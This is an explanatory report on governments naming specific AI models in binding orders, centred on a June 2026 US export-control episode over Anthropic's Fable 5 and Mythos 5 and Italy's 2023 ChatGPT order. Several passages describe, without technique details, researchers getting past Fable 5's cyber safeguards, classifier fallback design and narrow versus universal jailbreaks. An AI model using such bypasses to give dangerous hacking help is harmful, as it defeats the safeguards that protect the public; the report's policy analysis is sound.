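# What happens when regulators name specific AI models in binding orders and rules

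## What it means for a law or order to name an AI model

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence by setting a test, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, and applying the rule to every model that meets it. Occasionally, an authority instead names a particular AI system, or the company behind it, in a binding instrument, which is an order, rule, statute or official list that its addressees must obey or face a penalty. Italy's data protection authority did this to the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. The US Commerce Department did it in a June 2026 letter that named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. That letter is the clearest example of a named-model order, a binding order whose scope depends on the name of one or more AI models.

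An order that names a specific AI model can be issued quickly, but it can leave equally dangerous models unrestricted. Suppose two companies each sell a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. Both models have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm. A government orders one company to stop serving foreign customers, and the order names only that company's model. An attacker abroad can switch to the other model, so the public is not much safer, and only one of two firms in the same position faces restrictions. Yet officials may have had solid evidence about only one of the models. By naming it, they could act the same day, without first writing a definition that covers every similar system and nothing else.

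Events in 2026 came fairly close to this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert-level tasks in AISI's cyber suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. AISI also said GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences.

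Commerce named Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards, found Mythos 5 only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tests. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5, and that the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the capability was unique to one developer or model and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

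Whether Commerce had a reason to single out a particular model depends on what counts as the model. At launch, Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and if that was right, Commerce had a reason to single it out. But the order followed a report about what Amazon researchers had got Fable 5, the more restricted version, to do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Opus 4.8 could all identify the same flaws. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, but the test still points to a real difficulty, because "Fable 5" and "Mythos 5" are names for something with several layers, and the answer depends on which layer is meant.

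### Models, weights, safeguards and products

The most basic part of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. In technical discussions, "the model" often means little more than the weights and the architecture they fit into.

A developer usually sells a model's weights under a name together with safeguards: training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic calls them two "configurations" of one model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's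 answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic said happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5, with the same weights as Fable 5, performs far better. Jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, can close some of that gap, but how much varies greatly between jailbreaks.

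Anthropic decides what its model names cover, and it sometimes uses them inconsistently. Its launch post described a planned programme for biologists as access to Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed, but later counted those biologists among the future users of Mythos 5. The company also kept the name Fable 5 when it revised one set of the model's safeguards within two days of release, and again when it added a new cyber classifier at the end of June. If a regulator names "Fable 5" in an order, the company can still change what that name covers, which raises the question of when a modified model stops being the named one.

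A model is also distinct from the products that offer it. Customers can use Fable 5 through the Claude.ai website, the coding tool Claude Code, a programming interface (API) for software developers, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One product can also offer many models, and a single conversation can involve two when Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8.

These layers matter legally because a restriction can attach to any of them. Rozenshtein distinguished three things that an export control on AI might reach: the weights, the dangerous content that the model produces, or any access to the running model. The choice affects who is restricted. The weights of a model like Fable 5 never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would affect the company's own foreign employees but not ordinary users. An earlier American regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January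 2025, controlled weights until the Trump administration abandoned it. The law firm Mayer Brown read the June 2026 letter as the first time that Commerce had treated a model itself as the controlled item, and found no precedent for treating remote access as an export (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

### Four uses of a name in a legal text

Drafters put names into legal texts for different reasons, and the reason decides what happens when the named thing changes.

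The simplest reason to name a model in an order is to identify what the order covers. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it now needs a license for a specified export. Anthropic needed a license before giving "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person anywhere, as News Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States, because the deemed export doctrine treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's country. Without the model names, such a letter would give Anthropic nothing to comply with, so small differences in wording can matter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as covering "Anthropic's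 Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The version number probably excludes later Fable models, which the family name alone might cover.

A name can also be an entry on a list. A standing rule sets the consequences of being listed, and officials decide who or what to list, so adding or removing a name takes very little drafting. Lutnick used a small-scale version of this approach in his follow-up letter of June 26. He lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations in an Annex A and reserved the right to change that annex at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The annex named permitted customers, so a list can grant access as well as restrict it.

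Sometimes a drafter adds a name to a general rule only as an illustration. A regulator might restrict "models that can write working exploits for unknown flaws, such as Mythos 5". The name is only an illustration if the rule would cover the same things without it. Pure cases are hard to find in AI law. The nearest is section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, in which Congress told the Defense Department to remove certain AI from its systems within 30 days, as summarised in ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The ban covers systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its parent High Flyer, as well as those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. On that description, DeepSeek's models would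 probably fall under the ban without the name. But the name is probably more than an illustration, since the law firm Freshfields, in *AI supply chain and security*, read the provisions as aimed primarily at DeepSeek's corporate family.

Finally, a name can be the starting point of a definition. In the text that ETO reproduces, Congress defined "covered artificial intelligence" to include any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek develops. The definition also extends to High Flyer and to entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. This is a successor clause, wording that extends a named restriction to later versions, derivatives or successor companies. It prevents DeepSeek from avoiding the restriction by giving its next model a new name, but it makes the restriction somewhat less precise, because somebody has to decide what counts as a successor.

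### Naming a model, a product, a company or nobody

An order's reach also depends on whether it names a model, a product or a company. Suppose officials worry about Fable 5's skill at finding software flaws. If they name the model, the order applies to Fable 5 in every product that carries it, including Amazon's cloud, but not to Opus 4.8 in the same products. If they name Claude.ai, the order covers every model running there, including those that raise no concern, while Fable 5 stays on sale through Amazon. If they name Anthropic, the order can cover everything the company makes, now and in the future.

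Regulators can also write a criterion-based rule, which names no model and covers every model that meets a stated test, such as training compute or a measured capability. GPT-5.5 then falls under the rule if it meets the same test. Commerce can write such rules using its classification numbers, which sort goods and technology by kind. Mayer Brown suggested that once officials had identified the technical parameters that concerned them, they could publish a control in a holding category of that system, and every developer would know the thresholds. An entity-based rule places duties on a developer as a company, whichever models it makes. It differs from an order against a named company because it can apply to all developers above a certain size without naming any of them.

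Whether an order names an AI model depends on the name that defines the order's scope. The addressee's name doesn't determine this, because every order is addressed to somebody.

The Italian order restricted a company's data processing rather than banning a model. The authority, the Garante, directed it at OpenAI and limited the company's processing of personal data through its ChatGPT services, as Liguori and Foco explained in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). The follow-up decision, Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), addresses OpenAI as "developer and manager of ChatGPT" and covers the service in all its forms, including APIs, but does not name the underlying language model. The required remedies, which included a privacy notice, an age gate and a tool for objecting to the use of one's data in training, would have applied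 even if OpenAI had replaced that model.

The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which exports of controlled goods and technology need a license. An AI developer on it faces limits on what others may send it, whatever its own models are called. Commerce has generally used is-informed letters similarly, to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese counterparties, as Just Security explained in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In the letter to Anthropic, Lutnick instead named specific goods and barred their sale to all foreign persons everywhere.

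That letter is a true named-model order, but an unusual one, because both names refer to the same weights. If Commerce had named only Fable 5, whose safeguards the Amazon researchers had bypassed, Anthropic could have kept supplying the same weights to foreign partners as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Naming both prevented this. Two weeks later, Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to approved organisations but kept Fable 5 under restriction, even though it was the more heavily guarded model. That sequence is much easier to explain if officials cared mainly about who could use the model than if they were trying to control the weights.

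### What to compare naming with

Whether naming is a good idea depends largely on three effects. First, it may discourage disclosure. Developers look for dangerous capabilities in their own models and publish much of what they find, and outsiders such as the Amazon researchers look too. If a finding can lead the government to name a developer's model, the developer has less reason to look for such capabilities or report them. Second, naming sends customers, investors and rivals a signal about one firm, but they may not know how to interpret it. Just Security could see no clear reason why Commerce had picked out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company after an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Third, a rule that names specific models may soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1,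 twelve weeks after the release of the models that Lutnick named.

The fair comparison for each effect of naming is with an equally strict rule that names nobody. That rule would have the same license requirement, penalties and starting date, but would use a test to determine which models it covers. Otherwise, naming gets blamed for harshness, secrecy or haste, which a general rule can also have. For instance, Anthropic protested that the standard behind the letter would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer if the government applied it across the industry. That complaint is about strictness, and a general rule with the same standard would make the problem worse. The complaint that nobody could tell why these models were chosen and not others is about naming.

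A general rule as strict as an order that names a model can be hard to write. One option is to cover any model that can produce the exploit demonstration the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. According to Anthropic, every model it tried could do so, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rule would cover a large part of the market. A rule covering only models with the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 might apply to just one company's model, which would have much the same effect as naming it.

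## The United States order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for eighteen days in June 2026, using three letters from Lutnick to Anthropic. When *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reviewed the case in late July, the department had still not officially published the first letter, so its wording comes from copies that reporters saw. Much of the other information about the case comes from anonymous sources speaking for one side or the other. They contradict each other on some important points, including whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

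### Before the order

The government and Anthropic were already at odds when the models came out. In April, Anthropic had given its first Mythos model to twelve American technology and financial firms so that they could patch their own software before attackers had similar tools. It then gave the model to about 40 more companies, in consultation with US security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Citing The Washington Post, it adds that Anthropic subsequently told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

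According to the White House, the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access about two weeks before it imposed them. A source close to the company disputed this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying that Anthropic had cut off a global telecoms company without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If that is right, the later jailbreak report gave officials a reason to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

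Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government their frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as the law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). But several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case.

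Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. The difference matters because officials who had approved the release on Tuesday would have had more to explain on Friday than officials who had simply not objected.

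Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported that they could get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the government learned of the finding almost by accident, when chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

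Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a crackdown, although Rasser also describes it as a competitor. It has declined to discuss its conversations with the government. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, but cited a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked for feedback.

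Jeffrey Kessler, the official most directly responsible, gave a different explanation. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported, he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had called, but said of the decision, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. He also said that Commerce had not sent the letter to other departments for review, as happens with license applications, and did not have to. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) gives his account a little support by listing NSA reviewers alongside Amazon as having raised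 concerns, but it cites no source.

### The letter of June 12

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no detail beyond the words "national security threat". An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. Anthropic's side denies there was a retreat and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

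The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the text that News Times published, Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license." The requirement applied to a "foreign person," which for individuals means roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

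HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four acts that the letter treated as exports: sending a model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil. Anthropic could not do any of these without applying through a BIS web portal and citing the letter. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it by letter. If Anthropic disobeyed, it faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties", a phrase quoted in a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

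Lutnick's stated ground was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. He gave no facts to support it. Six days later, the four members of Congress who wrote to him were still asking for the factual basis, for the date on which anyone had first raised the concern with Anthropic, and for the criteria he would use to lift the requirement, as the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo shows. (Whether export law reaches remote use of a model at all is a separate dispute, over which one customer has sued.)

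Lutnick's order restricted foreign access to the models and did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This amounted to a recall of a product that, in Anthropic's words, was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m., while Opus 4.8 and the company's other models stayed available.

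The models went offline because the order took effect immediately and imposed a nationality test, not because it named them. A general rule with both features would probably have taken other labs' best models offline too.

### The government's case

The government could begin its case with Anthropic's own description of its models. In April the company had held back the first Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. At the end of June it still ranked Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using those abilities. If outside testers could get past them within two days, officials had reason to worry about what a foreign intelligence service could do with more time, even if the first result was modest. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*,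 quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that if a company described its product "as a munition in every press release", a government would eventually believe it.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the case for the order in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails that kept Fable 5's users from the full abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused because he did not think the bypass was serious. Sacks argued that a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable was serious. He wrote that the administration had issued the order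 "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Sacks said he believed all this to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so even the best named account is second-hand. Unnamed officials gave a similar account. Senior White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and Politico reported that Bessent had told Amodei on one call that Amodei was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

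The order applied only to Anthropic's models. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government first. This is the best answer to the charge of singling out one company, because it in effect describes a general criterion that only one developer's models met. But the official gave no figure for the bar, and the answer is hard to accept without one because GPT-5.5 slightly outscored Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

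The White House may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This would explain details that a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not, such as Lutnick's emphasis on foreign military intelligence. In April, unauthorised outsiders had already reached the restricted model using information from a data breach. However, the report about China relies on one unnamed person, and Albergotti could not say which group it was or how the White House knew. Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

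Some people outside government were sympathetic to the government. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of a military-intelligence risk a factual basis, although the firm found no precedent for using such a finding to impose a worldwide license requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts who took Anthropic's warnings about its models as sincere thought the company might have been reckless to release Fable 5 at all.

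### Anthropic's case

In a statement that Friday night, Anthropic replied that the government had recalled a model over a minor finding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The flaws Fable 5 had found were few, simple and already known, the company said, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic relied on a distinction between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not rule out jailbreaks, and suspected that no other developer could either. It aimed to keep them narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch misuse by monitoring.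 To help with this, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. By this reasoning, if a narrow jailbreak was enough for a recall, any developer's model could be recalled.

It seems fairly clear that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. An official said so, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily. It is much less clear whether Anthropic also refused to repair the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained only a demand to take Fable 5 down. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue". Anthropic would also have had little time to attempt a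 repair in 90 minutes.

In comparison tests that Anthropic published on June 30, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Those three models could do this too, as could Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT-5.4. The result for Kimi K2.7 is the most awkward for the government, because the model comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and an American license requirement does little to keep it from Chinese or Russian intelligence.

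Anthropic, a party to the dispute, ran these tests itself and reported that the models "could" match Fable 5, without giving success rates or the number of attempts. But outside opinion mostly agreed with the company. Many cybersecurity experts told Fortune the same thing about GPT-5.5, and within two days more than 80 security executives and specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic showed it to her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

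If the comparison tests are right, this finding gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests do not settle whether someone who had got this far could have gone further, which was the stronger part of the government's worry.

Anthropic responded that Amazon's researchers had not reached any of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it said the researchers had only got into this margin. If so, the classifiers had worked roughly as intended. But this is the claim outsiders are least able to check. In July, Rasser still found the technical details unclear and could not tell whether any third party had validated them.

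### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, took part in the later negotiations, while Amodei stayed in the background. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that, according to people familiar with the talks, this arrangement reduced the friction.

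Lutnick addressed his second letter, on June 26, to Brown. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Annex A listed the partners, more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the first letter had barred from using the company's best systems.

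The letter changed nothing for Fable 5, and the remaining requirements were to stay in force "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Besides his power over the annex, Lutnick reserved the broader right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" on both models if circumstances changed, Axios reported. He did not explain which risks Anthropic had dealt with or how. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

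The third letter ended the restrictions four days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's June 30 post: "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." He cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

Lutnick again kept the power to change his decision. Commerce could bring the license requirement back if circumstances changed or, under a new condition, "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane found that the letter gave no criteria for deciding when that had happened and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

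### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company did not say how much more often.

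Blocked requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, which was just as able to do what Amazon had reported, according to Anthropic's own tests. So either the fix removed very little danger because there was very little to remove, or the tests understate what Fable 5 could do. Anthropic would presumably accept the first explanation, since it says it made the change even though the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

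According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane repeats this as an independent finding, but it is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view. If the account is accurate and covers the old safeguards too, it is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. CAISI is part of Commerce, which issued the order, and Kessler had named it as the body that assesses such risks for the department. CAISI may have been more worried on June 12 than at the end of the month, or officials may have relied mainly on something else, such as the suspected Chinese access. CAISI's own assessment from before the order would help settle this.

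In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company's announcement on the same day went into more detail. Anthropic undertook to:

- give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and lend them staff during testing;
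- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, share new safeguards for independent testing, and send over its threat intelligence reports before publishing them;
- create teams and set aside computing power for joint research on the government's priorities;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It described its commitments to the government as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the company gave up. The exact terms Lutnick had in mind remain undisclosed.

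Lutnick's order restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but he lifted the restriction partly in exchange for Anthropic's promises to cooperate on models it had not yet released. Commerce reserved the power to reimpose the license requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic falls short of those promises on any later model. For Anthropic, this works somewhat like an entity-based rule, except that it applies to one company and its terms are not public. The government also kept some say over Mythos 5 after the license requirement ended. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when its other partners, in the United States and abroad, could regain access to the model.

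## Italy's ChatGPT order and other orders against named chatbots

Italy's restriction on ChatGPT lasted four weeks in the spring of 2023, and it is much better documented than the American one. The Garante published its order, and twelve days later it listed what OpenAI had to do to restore the service in Italy. It later fined the company €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

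### The urgent order of March 30, 2023

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued order no. 112 alone. The Garante's internal rules allow this when there is no time to convene its board, but such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at a meeting within 30 days. The board ratified order no. 112 on April 8.

In the order, available in English as *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023), Stanzione cited "numerous media reports" about ChatGPT and made four findings. OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with that data. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. Stanzione concluded that OpenAI was breaching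 five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Stanzione ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order. The company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. Disobeying could bring up to two years in prison under Italian law, as well as fines under the GDPR. Stanzione set no conditions for lifting the restriction, and the Garante would decide again after its investigation.

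OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The Italian restriction depended on users' location, which a website can estimate from an internet address, so ChatGPT could stay online in the rest of the world. That had been impossible for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Lutnick's test was based on nationality.

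The order applied to ChatGPT, not to the models behind it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) point out in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* that Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology. They add that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard stayed available too, though Bertomeu and colleagues say Bard did not launch in Europe until July.

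The Garante's order bound only OpenAI, but it enforced an existing rule that applied to other companies too. Any company that offered Europeans a chatbot trained on text from the web needed a legal basis for using the personal data in that text. Lutnick, by contrast, created a license requirement that no other developer faced. OpenAI's rivals in Europe, unlike Anthropic's American rivals, could therefore expect the same treatment, although the Garante still had to choose to pursue them.

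### How the Garante learned of the data breach

On March 20, ten days before the order, a bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial credit card details. Stanzione did not mention the bug in his order, but the news agency report *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (AGI, 2023) included it when the Garante announced the restriction the day after the order.

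The Garante's later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante privacy, 2024), gives the fullest account. The Garante opened its inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the bug. OpenAI then publicly confirmed the incident and said which data it involved.

OpenAI said it fixed the bug the same day. On March 23 it reported the breach to the data protection authority in Ireland, where it was about to set up a subsidiary, with a count of the people who might be affected in each EU country. On March 24 it posted a notice on its website and emailed them all, including 440 people in Italy. It did not report the breach to the Garante, and said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would pass the information on.

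The press had the story before OpenAI's public notice, so the notice did not start the Italian inquiry. But the Garante later used OpenAI's messages to users as evidence against it. Under the GDPR, a company must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours unless the breach poses no risk to people. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In its charges of January 2024, the Garante reasoned that by informing users, OpenAI had effectively admitted that the risk was high. OpenAI replied that it had not considered the risk high and had informed users voluntarily.

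A cautious company lawyer could draw opposite lessons from this. The Garante charged OpenAI with failing to notify it of the bug, which is a reason to report more. But if a voluntary warning to users counts as an admission, companies have a reason not to send one. The case is also an imperfect guide to how developers will treat dangerous capabilities. Users could see the wrong chat titles, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the bug quiet, but a developer can often keep quiet about a dangerous capability it finds in its own tests.

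### Nine measures and the return of ChatGPT

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on April 3, and its executives spoke to the board by video on April 5. In letters over the next two days it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the restriction. On April 11 the Garante ordered nine measures. It would suspend the restriction once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI had to:

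1. publish a notice explaining, to users and non-users alike, how it used their data for training;
2. give non-users in Italy a way to object to this use;
3. give people in Italy a way to correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers or, if correction was technically impossible, to have the data erased;
4. show users the notice before they registered;
5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
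6. give users a way to object too, if it chose legitimate interest;
7. ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away minors;
8. submit a plan for verifying ages by May 31, and start carrying it out by September 30;
9. run an information campaign in the main Italian media by May 15, with content agreed with the Garante.

The next day, the Garante said in a statement, *ChatGPT* (Garante privacy, 2023), that the first seven measures would remove the urgency behind the restriction. OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had complied, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

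The Garante let the service return even though OpenAI had not followed the list exactly. OpenAI's age gate admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who said a parent had agreed. The company said it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and it offered an email address and a form in the meantime.

For the media campaign, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave an interview to one newspaper, and the company placed notices in two. The Garante objected that it had not agreed to the campaign in advance, and later counted it among OpenAI's infringements. For age verification, OpenAI hired Yoti, whose tools include one that estimates a person's age from a selfie.

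Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the ban had a considerable effect even though the fine did not survive, because within weeks OpenAI changed a product with hundreds of millions of users. That seems right for the measures on the list. The article also credits the European investigations of 2023 with helping to push OpenAI into setting up a European office, but the dates support this claim less well. OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary on March 24, six days before the order, and says that in January it had already started documenting its legal basis for using personal data.

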